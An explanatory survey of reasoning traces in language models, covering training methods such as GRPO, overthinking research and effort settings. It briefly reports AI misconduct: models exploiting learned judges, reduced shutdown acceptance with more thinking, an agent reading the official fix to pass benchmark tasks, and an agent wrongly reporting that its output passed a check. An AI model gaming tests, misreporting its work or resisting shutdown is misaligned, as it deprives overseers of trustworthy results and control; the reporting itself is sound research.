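# Keeping the reasoning of language models useful, checkable and bounded in length

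## What is a reasoning trace, and how do models learn to write one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, a chain of thought, or just thinking. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against the comparison with people that these names invite, and defines a reasoning model only by its output, an intermediate text that works through a question step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made such models popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described how to train a reasoning model. Reasoning has since become a standard part of new model releases.

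Take the problem 17 × 24. A trace for it might run like this (the example is invented):

> 24 is 20 + 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. Total 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. So 340 + 68 = 408. Check it the other way: 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408. Good.

The answer that follows is just "408". Real traces for hard problems run to many pages, but they contain much the same steps: a breakdown of the problem, a mistake, a correction, and a second check that doesn't change the answer.

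### Tokens, budgets and effort settings

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces one token at a time and computes each from all the text before it, including its own trace. Written working can therefore make the next step easier: once 340 and 68 are in the trace, the model only has to add them.

Special markers separate the trace from the answer. For example, the prompt template in DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The trace continues until the model writes the closing marker or an external limit cuts it off.

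That limit is the token budget, the largest number of tokens the model may write, and companies differ in what they count towards it. OpenAI lets developers cap the trace and the answer together. Its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and a response that hits the cap is marked incomplete. This can happen before any visible text appears, and then the user pays for the thinking but gets no answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave at least 25,000 tokens of room. According to Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking*, developers set two numbers for its Claude models. One is a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which is only a target for the trace, and the other is a hard limit on everything the model writes. Google lets developers cap the thinking alone in its older Gemini models.

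Newer models mostly take an effort setting instead. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a developer asks for a fixed thinking budget, and Gemini 3 models take a thinking level. An effort setting shifts how much the model tends to think, but the length still varies with the problem, and the cap on total output remains the only hard limit. At low effort, according to Anthropic, Claude may skip thinking altogether on easy inputs.

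### Learning from written examples

The simplest way to teach a model to write traces is to train it on examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect problems with good worked solutions and adjust the model to make each next token of those solutions more probable. DeepSeek-AI used a few thousand such examples, which it calls cold-start data, to give R1 a readable, conversational style of reasoning. At a later stage, it had a partly trained model write many candidate solutions, kept the best, and trained on those. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, reports that this second set had about 800,000 samples, some of them for tasks that need no reasoning.

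When a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate example traces from a larger, stronger one (the teacher), the method is called distillation. DeepSeek-AI distilled R1 into several small models, which reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. Distillation can cheaply pass on an ability that was expensive to produce, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their traces private. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation.

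A weakness of imitation is that it trains the model to reproduce every token of an example, the detours as well as the useful steps. DeepSeek-AI also argues that examples written by people tend to leave out reflection and checking that a model could use, and that they limit the model to human ways of solving the problem.

### Learning from checked answers

The alternative is to let the model try problems and reward it when it succeeds. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem, or runs tests for a coding problem. According to Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*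 (2026), fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment, as checked by a program.

The most common algorithm for the job is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method needs an extra model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO gets its yardstick from the attempts themselves. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. The checker gives each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

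$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Training makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. Two further terms keep any single update small and hold the model near a reference copy of itself.

Suppose four rollouts on 17 × 24 end in 408, 408, 398 and 398. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1, −1. (Some versions divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) does, which turns the 1 into about 0.87.) Other splits give other values:

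| Right answers out of four | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | no update | – |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success and strongly discourages a lone failure. When all four rollouts get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update for a problem scales with the group's standard deviation, so the update is largest when half the rollouts are right. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight.

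DeepSeek-AI trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 rollouts for each problem. It gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for correct format, which only encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI decided against using learned judges for answers or individual steps because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

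So the reward doesn't depend on the trace, but training still changes the trace, because GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its tokens. Suppose a rollout writes 17 × 4 = 58, never corrects it, and still gives the correct answer, 408. It earns the full reward, and if other rollouts in its group failed, training makes the false line more probable. If a rollout's working is flawless but it gets the last digit of the answer wrong, training makes its good steps less probable. Over many thousands of rollouts, sound steps should be reinforced more than unsound ones because they lead to right answers more often, but this is a statistical tendency that the reward does not enforce.

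R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added the cold-start examples and a small reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward depends on the trace itself, though only on the language of its words, and it slightly lowered performance.

### Why longer thinking caught on

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, rather than when it trains. Writing a longer trace is one way to do it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with both more training and more thinking time. With a single attempt at each 2024 problem, o1 solved 74% on average, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than the length of their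 thinking, so the curve for o1 alone is better evidence that thinking time matters. OpenAI drew that curve on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the computation, so further gains in accuracy took increasingly large amounts of computation.

Models can learn to write longer traces without being told to, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed. Over its training, accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew steadily longer, with more checking, more backtracking and, at one point, a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait". The fact that accuracy and length rose together doesn't prove that one drives the other, though a longer trace plausibly helps by giving the model room to catch a mistake or abandon a bad approach. A change partway through training comes closer to testing this. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-AI doubled the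 maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off useful work.

The scores at each stage of the full R1's training also show how much reinforcement learning contributed. After training on the small set of cold-start examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

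### What people want from a trace

A trace should help the model reach the right answer, it should be checkable by another person or program, and it should end. The outcome reward reinforces the first property directly and the other two only incidentally.

"Can be checked" covers three separate properties. The first is that the steps are correct, with no uncorrected errors such as 17 × 4 = 58. The second is that a reader can reach the answer from the steps. A trace that says only "split the second number, multiply, add" contains no error but lacks this property. The third is that the model relied on the steps, rather than settling on 408 before writing the first line. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) call the second property sufficiency and the third causal importance. They point out that a trace can have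 either one without the other, because a model can write tidy working that has no bearing on its answer, or depend heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to follow. They test causal importance by cutting the trace short and seeing whether the answer changes.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning of many commercial models because the raw trace is hidden. OpenAI offers a summary on request, the sample request in Anthropic's guide also returns a summary, and Google provides "thought summaries" while applying its budgets to the raw thoughts. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it wanted to monitor the trace for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user. This meant not training the model to make its trace look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users text that had not had such training. It also cited competitive advantage. A summary doesn't let readers check the trace itself, even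 if it is accurate. Researchers who need the raw text can use openly available models, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen and Llama.

The outcome reward depends on when a rollout ends only if the rollout fills its whole token budget without giving an answer, which leaves the checker nothing to mark as right. Otherwise, a correct rollout of 300 tokens earns the same reward as a correct rollout of 30,000. The original GRPO formula also has a bias towards length. Verma notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this bias.

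## When is extra thinking wasted, and when does it make the answer worse?

Suppose a model working on 17 × 24 reaches 408 and keeps writing. If its final answer is still 408, the extra text has wasted time and money, and if it switches to 398, the extra text has also made the answer wrong. People call both cases overthinking, but they need different measurements, and showing that a model wrote more than it needed to doesn't show that the extra text made its answers worse.

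### Wasted tokens

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) brought the term "overthinking" into use for reasoning models. In its opening example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, was asked to add 2 and 3. It wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, which included counting objects, converting to Roman numerals and using modular arithmetic. All 13 gave the answer 5, and the first took 39 tokens.

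A solution, in their sense, is a stretch of output that states an answer. They built two measures on this. Outcome efficiency is the share of the output that the model needed to reach its first correct solution, averaged over $N$ problems:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{F_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{F_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote for problem $i$, and $F_i$ is the number up to the end of the first correct solution, or 0 if the response contains no correct solution. Process efficiency ignores correctness and looks at variety:

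$$\text{process efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{D_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{D_N}{T_N}\right)$$

where $D_i$ counts the tokens in solutions whose strategy hasn't already appeared in the same response. Another language model sorted the solutions by strategy.

An invented trace for 17 × 24 shows how the two come apart:

| Solution | Working | Tokens | New strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408 | 40 | yes |
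| 2 | the same sum again | 30 | no |
| 3 | 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 408 | 50 | yes |
| 4 | the first sum a third time | 30 | no |
| 5 | 17 × 25 − 17 = 408 | 50 | yes |

The model reached the answer after 40 of its 200 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 20%. Solutions 1, 3 and 5 take up 140 tokens, so process efficiency is 70%.

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 had outcome efficiencies of 52% and 51% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and lower ones, 42% and 46%, on primary-school word problems. Among responses that contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 at the two hardest. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, and the models tended not to try a new method until the third.

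Outcome efficiency is a harsh measure, because it counts every check that confirms a correct answer as waste. When a model starts a check, it doesn't yet know whether its answer is right, and in a few per cent of cases the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues roughly measured the effect of removing checks by training QwQ on trimmed versions of its own responses. When the preferred examples stopped at the first correct solution, the average response to MATH500 shrank from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%, a loss of ten problems. When the examples kept one further correct solution, the model used 1,331 tokens and scored 92.8%. One check therefore seems to have been useful, but most of the checking after it wasn't. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, training with the further solution nearly halved the tokens, and the model solved one fewer problem.

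Outcome efficiency also doesn't show when extra thinking makes the answer worse, because it depends only on when the first correct solution appears, not on the final answer. A trace that reaches the correct answer, 408, after 40 tokens but finishes on 398 after 200 scores 20%, the same as the trace in the table.

### Right answers lost along the way

To find those cases, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, checked what a model would have answered at each stage of its trace. They let the model write a full trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and cut it before the first step and after every step. They ended each cut trace with the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, so that the model had to give an answer.

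The minimum reasoning a model needs for a question is the number of steps before its first correct forced answer. Any further steps are overthinking. Overthinking is verbose if the full trace still ends in the right answer and harmful if it ends in a wrong one. Suppose the forced answers for 17 × 24, which is 408, are 398, 408, 408, 418, 408 and 398, in that order. The minimum is one step, and the overthinking is harmful because the final answer is wrong, regardless of the answers in between. The harmful-overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which the model reaches a correct forced answer but ends with a wrong one.

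Most of the experiments used models that answer questions about images. There, stopping each trace at its first correct forced answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. The text-only results are more dramatic. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the figures are percentages correct:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer |
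|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The gap between the last two columns is the harmful-overthinking rate, which is 20 to 22% on GPQA and 33% on AIME. On AIME, Qwen3 wrote 373 steps on average, and the best stopping points came after about 30 steps.

The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. Any correct forced answer also counts, even if it was a lucky guess. On a four-option question, ten independent random guesses would include the right option 94% of the time, and a GPQA trace here offers well over a hundred chances. Forced answers from neighbouring steps are far from independent, so luck has a much smaller effect than this, though it still has some.

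Caldarella and colleagues have a decent reply to the objection that luck explains the result. If it did, the harmful rate should be highest on multiple-choice questions, but in their image benchmarks it was 11% for multiple choice and 24% for free-form questions. The rate was highest of all on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a blind guess is unlikely to be right. Still, a model can guess a plausible number from a half-finished trace before the reasoning supports it, so the rates are best taken as upper limits on how often a model truly solved the problem and then lost the solution.

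In some cases, extra thinking clearly makes the answer worse. One model correctly counted six bricks missing from a wall, then wrongly added that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. A judge model sorted 4,842 harmful traces by type of error. For every model on every benchmark, the most common error was either misreading the image or faulty logic, rather than arithmetic. The faulty logic included answers that contradicted the model's own explanation.

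Ending each trace as soon as five forced answers in a row agreed cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but raised the harmful rate from 10.1% to 18.4%. Presumably some traces switch from a right answer to a wrong one and later switch back, and the early stop ended them before they switched back.

### Long traces, wrong answers and hard problems

A simpler way to look for harm is to compare the lengths of right and wrong traces. But hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the wrong traces could be longer even if the extra length did no harm.

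A plot of accuracy against length can slope steeply downwards even when length has no effect on accuracy, because harder problems can lead to both longer traces and more errors. For example, a model might write 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and get 95 right, then write 10,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems and get 40 right. Even if thinking more or less would not have changed a single answer, the wrong traces would average about 9,300 tokens and the right ones about 3,700. It is realistic to assume that models write more on harder problems, since Chen and colleagues found that token counts rose steadily with difficulty in both of their models.

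Comparing several attempts at the *same* question removes this problem, but an error can still be the cause of the extra length. An attempt that takes a wrong turn early may run long because the model keeps finding contradictions and trying to fix them. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to vary it directly, by changing the budget or effort setting, and compare the results on the same questions.

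The confound also affects a curve in *Thinking Past the Answer*. The chance that the model is still correct drops to about 20% roughly a hundred steps after its first correct forced answer. But only traces that continue for those hundred steps contribute to that figure, and they probably come from the harder questions.

### Tasks on which longer thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) made both of the better comparisons in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Inverse scaling means results get worse as computation increases. In the first comparison, they asked models for more or less thinking, using phrases such as "think harder" with a stated token budget or, for OpenAI's models, the effort setting. In the second, they mentioned no budget, drew five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

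They designed the tasks to bring out failures. The counting questions begin with something like "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five irrelevant probability puzzles or snippets of Python code, and end by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In the grades task, a model predicts students' marks from data on their habits. The logic puzzles give clues about several people and their properties, and the model has to work out who has what. For Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

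| Task | More thinking on request | Longer of the model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability puzzles | Opus 4 falls; o3 steady; R1 shows no clear fall | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90%; R1 from 70% to 30% with five puzzles; o3 falls slightly |
| Counting, with code | Opus 4 falls to about 80%; o3 improves; R1 steady | Opus 4 falls less; o3 mixed; R1 steady |
| Predicting grades, no examples given | Opus 4 worsens; R1 partly; o3 noisy | Mostly flat or noisy |
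| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rises, falls and recovers; o3 noisy; R1 falls | All three fall |

The reasoning traces suggest that models miscounted because they tried to use everything in the prompt, returning to the distractors even after considering the simple answer. They did worse when the question resembled a well-known problem. One question describes a room of people and the odds of a shared birthday, but the task is only to count the rooms. Models wrote that it was like the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead.

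Claude Opus 4 made a different kind of error on the grades task, where study hours are the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73 in the real data. Without thinking, it relied sensibly on study hours, but the more it thought, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning itself caused the decline comes from Claude Opus 4 on the counting questions. It was almost perfect with thinking switched off and got worse when the researchers asked for more thinking, on questions whose answer never changes. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence, because accuracy fell much more consistently with length when the models chose how long to think than when the researchers requested a budget. Gema and colleagues conclude that models allocate their thinking badly when they choose its length.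 But the same pattern would appear if attempts that had already gone wrong simply ran longer, and the long traces did contain a lot of second-guessing around contradictions. On the other hand, the requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so they may have been too weak to show the full effect.

The effect is also not general. The same researchers had to build new tasks because accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks held up with longer reasoning. They also asked models whether they would accept being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in 60% of its answers with little thinking and 47% with a lot, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no trend.

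Distractors seem to matter beyond toy questions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the five-attempt comparison on four existing benchmarks, with and without misleading material in the prompt. Without it, longer attempts did worse on two benchmarks and better on the other two, which test simulated customer service and questions that need several facts. With the misleading material, longer attempts did worse for every model on all four benchmarks. The material also made the traces longer. Since this comparison ranks a model's own attempts, it can't show whether the extra length caused the errors or resulted from them.

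### Dropping a good line too soon

A long trace may contain little thought about any one idea. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for models that start many approaches and pursue none of them far enough. On this view, some long traces end in wrong answers because the model gave up on a promising approach too early.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) counts how often models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 abandon an approach too early, using a threshold of 100 tokens. They did so more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. Difficulty is again a confound, because a hard problem gives a model more reason to change approach and more chances to fail.

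The remedy in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* is a better test because it changes the switching directly. Without retraining the model, it lowers the probability of words that announce a new approach, for a set number of tokens after each approach begins. One parameter sets the strength of this penalty and another sets its duration. QwQ-32B-Preview did better on all of the difficult test sets with the penalty, so at least some of its switching had been premature.

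### What higher effort buys

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The broadest evidence on current models comes from Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026). *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compares effort settings on the same tasks for eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA, need a single response. The other two, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, need an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many turns. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software, and the study used 44 of its tasks.

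Higher effort usually raised the total score. Between low and xhigh (extra high) effort, GPT-5.6-luna went from 76% to 97% on AIME and from 49% to 71% on Terminal-Bench. But a model can score higher overall and still fail questions it solved at lower effort. When Inkling moved from low to medium on GPQA, it gained 16 questions net but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

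GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at the high setting and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved. Because of the cost, Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per setting, and they warn that some of these reversals are chance. This one could easily be, because if each of the 13 changed tasks had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time.

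As a check, the researchers used published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Each of the five models they could compare still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 90 solved tasks to 85 between high and xhigh. The losses came at about the rate that chance would produce, so the researchers call them observed reversals and don't claim that higher effort lowers the odds on any given task. Still, a user who runs a task only once may see it fail at a higher effort setting even though it works at a low one.

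The evidence of waste is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not have led to more solutions. The average cost at the highest effort was up to 42 times the cost at the lowest, though other increases were far smaller, such as 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench. Longer thinking accounted for only part of the extra cost. On the easy SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6-sol made 15 model calls per task at low effort and 28 at xhigh, and each call reprocessed the whole growing history. The cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

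For the same reason, turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning.

At higher effort, the agents also checked their own work more, both on tasks they passed at the lowest and highest effort and on tasks they failed at both, so the extra checking often made no difference to the result. Sometimes the checks missed errors. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own test for it. The low-effort run passed.

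On SWE-Bench Pro, agents at high effort were also much more likely to look up the answer. The original test environment contained each project's later history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, it scored 59% at both settings. With 44 tasks the figures are imprecise, but GPT-5.6-sol's apparent gain from thinking seems to have come largely from finding the answer in the files. Kimi K3 still improved in the corrected environment, from 55% at its lowest effort to 70% at its highest.

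### Where more effort pays

On some recent benchmarks, effort determines whether a model succeeds. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents measured the thermal properties of a material by designing experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In the critical tasks, the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The agent had to report each property as a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

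Claude Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the truth 62% of the time at its default effort and 97% of the time at xhigh. Its interval score, which adds the width of a range to a steep penalty for missing the truth, was 28 times better at xhigh than at default, and 23 times better at max, the higher setting. Its scores also improved on control tasks where nothing was wrong, so the gain didn't come from giving vaguer ranges. At xhigh it identified the missing physics in 92% of runs, up from 35% at default, and used a median of 47,000 output tokens per run, up from 3,500. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved greatly at max.

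Other models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open models Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, showed no detectable gain from their highest settings. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a median of 70,000 tokens by default and still captured the truth only 38% of the time. Weston and colleagues conclude that the newer Claude models already had the ability to correct for a bad simulator but needed more thinking to use it.

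Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, already thinks at length by default, and reducing its effort to low made its interval score 12 times worse. At max effort it did slightly worse than at its default, but 60 of its 66 runs hit the experiment's limit on input tokens, so this is weak evidence that the extra thinking itself did harm.

Two other benchmarks compare low and high effort directly. In *CaveBench* (2026), by Lin, Yang and colleagues, a model sees seven images from inside a physical apparatus and has to infer which outside controls somebody operated at each of six steps. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHarness*, put an agent among other agents that give it outdated or contradictory reports, and test whether it finds out the truth and repairs the system. The figures are percentages of tasks fully solved:

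| Task | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring hidden controls | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5 | – | 74.0 |
| Inferring hidden controls | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | – | 8.0 |
| Resolving conflicting reports | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| Resolving conflicting reports | Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.2 |

The same change of setting helped one model on the hidden-controls task and halved the score of another. Lin and colleagues suggest that more effort can lead a model to use more details from the images without ensuring that it reads them correctly, and that the misread details then affect the rest of its reasoning. That would most hurt models that read images poorly. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had mixed results across types of apparatus. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in transparent material. Each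 apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

Claude Opus 5 improved little with more effort and not at all above medium. Claude Sonnet 5 improved at each step, but even at its highest effort it scored below Opus 5 at low. For these tasks, choosing the stronger model helped more than raising the weaker model's effort, though it cost more.

### Starting low and escalating

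A user can't easily tell beforehand which kind of task they have, and neither can a model. When Sun and colleagues had models pick their own effort setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than picking at random.

Their alternative is to start at the lowest reasoning effort, check the result, and retry once at the highest effort only if the check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, the median saving across models was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, counting failed first attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 89% of tasks instead of 83%, at 17% lower cost. But four of the eight models cost more on Terminal-Bench with this method, because too many of their first attempts failed.

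The rule never solved fewer tasks than fixed top effort, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers reconstructed the policy from runs they already had, counting a task as solved if either the low run or the high run succeeded. The total therefore couldn't come out below that of the high runs alone. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt, which they did with the repeated runs from DeepSWE. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

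| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |

Two attempts at xhigh solve the most tasks. For GPT-5.6-sol, starting at low effort and escalating lowers the success rate by three points but costs over a third less, a trade many users would accept. For GPT-5.6-luna, the low attempt almost always fails on these tasks, so escalation usually wastes a run. Two xhigh attempts cost 12 cents more than escalation and raise the success rate by 13 points.

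Counting the user's waiting time can increase the saving from escalation. When the researchers priced that time at the average American hourly wage and assumed that the user does nothing else while the model writes, the saving for GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench grew from 5% to 20%.

All of this depends on a reliable outside check that can detect a failed first attempt. A programmer with good tests has one, but someone who wants a contract reviewed usually doesn't. Asking the model whether it succeeded is a poor substitute, because its own checks can pass work that fails the real test.

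## Why does training make traces longer than they need to be?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why traces grow during reinforcement learning. Longer thinking may solve more problems and so earn more reward. Surplus tokens don't reduce the reward, so training does little to remove them. A detail of the training formula may penalize long failed attempts too little, and training on problems that the model can't solve may lengthen its attempts. Models that learn by imitation may also copy their teachers' habit of writing long traces. Several of these causes can operate at once, which makes them hard to separate.

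### Longer thinking can earn more reward

Some problems take more steps than a model usually writes. On those problems, its longer rollouts are right more often, so GRPO gives them positive advantages and makes long traces more likely. This is the usual explanation for why length and accuracy rose together during training in *DeepSeek-R1*.

If this explanation is correct, growth should depend on the training problems, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues trained an image-reading Qwen model on science and chart questions, and its responses got shorter. When they added about 17,000 harder mathematics problems, the responses got longer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to MATH500 were 433 to 557 tokens long after every reinforcement-learning run, compared with 466 before training. *Likelihood-Based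 Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a log-probability as the reward instead of checking the answer. On tasks without checkable answers, traces shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered, possibly because shorter traces earned higher rewards at the start.

Added length doesn't automatically help, though. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded a small visual model directly for longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy barely changed.

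### Surplus tokens cost nothing

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) blame most overthinking on outcome rewards that ignore length. They forced an answer after every step of 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models. Depending on the model and benchmark, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the first correct forced answer. Even on the hardest level of MATH500, the share was 46% to 85%. Some of the early correct answers may be guesses.

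They also prove that, in a simplified setting, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal if length carries no penalty. In this setting, a problem requires $K$ successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$. At every point the language model can attempt a step, write filler or stop.

That claim is too strong, because a model that stops as soon as it has made $K$ successful steps always earns the reward and needs only $K/p$ attempts on average. With $K = 2$ and $p = 1/2$, that is four attempts. The improved strategy that Zhai and colleagues construct in their proof also has a finite average length.

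The theorem does hold if the model can't detect whether it has succeeded. With $K = 1$ and $p = 1/2$, the chance of success is 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten, but it never reaches 100%, so another attempt always helps a little. Real models are in between because they can detect correct answers, but not reliably. For them, another check is worth making, however many tokens it takes, if it has any chance of catching an error and little chance of introducing one.

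The lack of a length penalty helps explain why surplus text persists through training, but it is a weaker explanation of why the text appears in the first place. If two correct rollouts get equal rewards, the reward doesn't favor the longer one. In *ExpThink* (2026), the average length of a model's shortest correct trace so far on each problem fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 over some 55 training steps, while its mean trace length fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. The shortest length so far can't rise as the model makes more attempts, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, the model could sometimes write short correct traces but usually didn't.

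### Dividing by length weakens the penalty on long failures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a more specific cause in the GRPO formula. Without the terms that limit the size of each update, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{L_1} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{L_G}\right), \qquad S_i = A_i\,(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,L_i})$$

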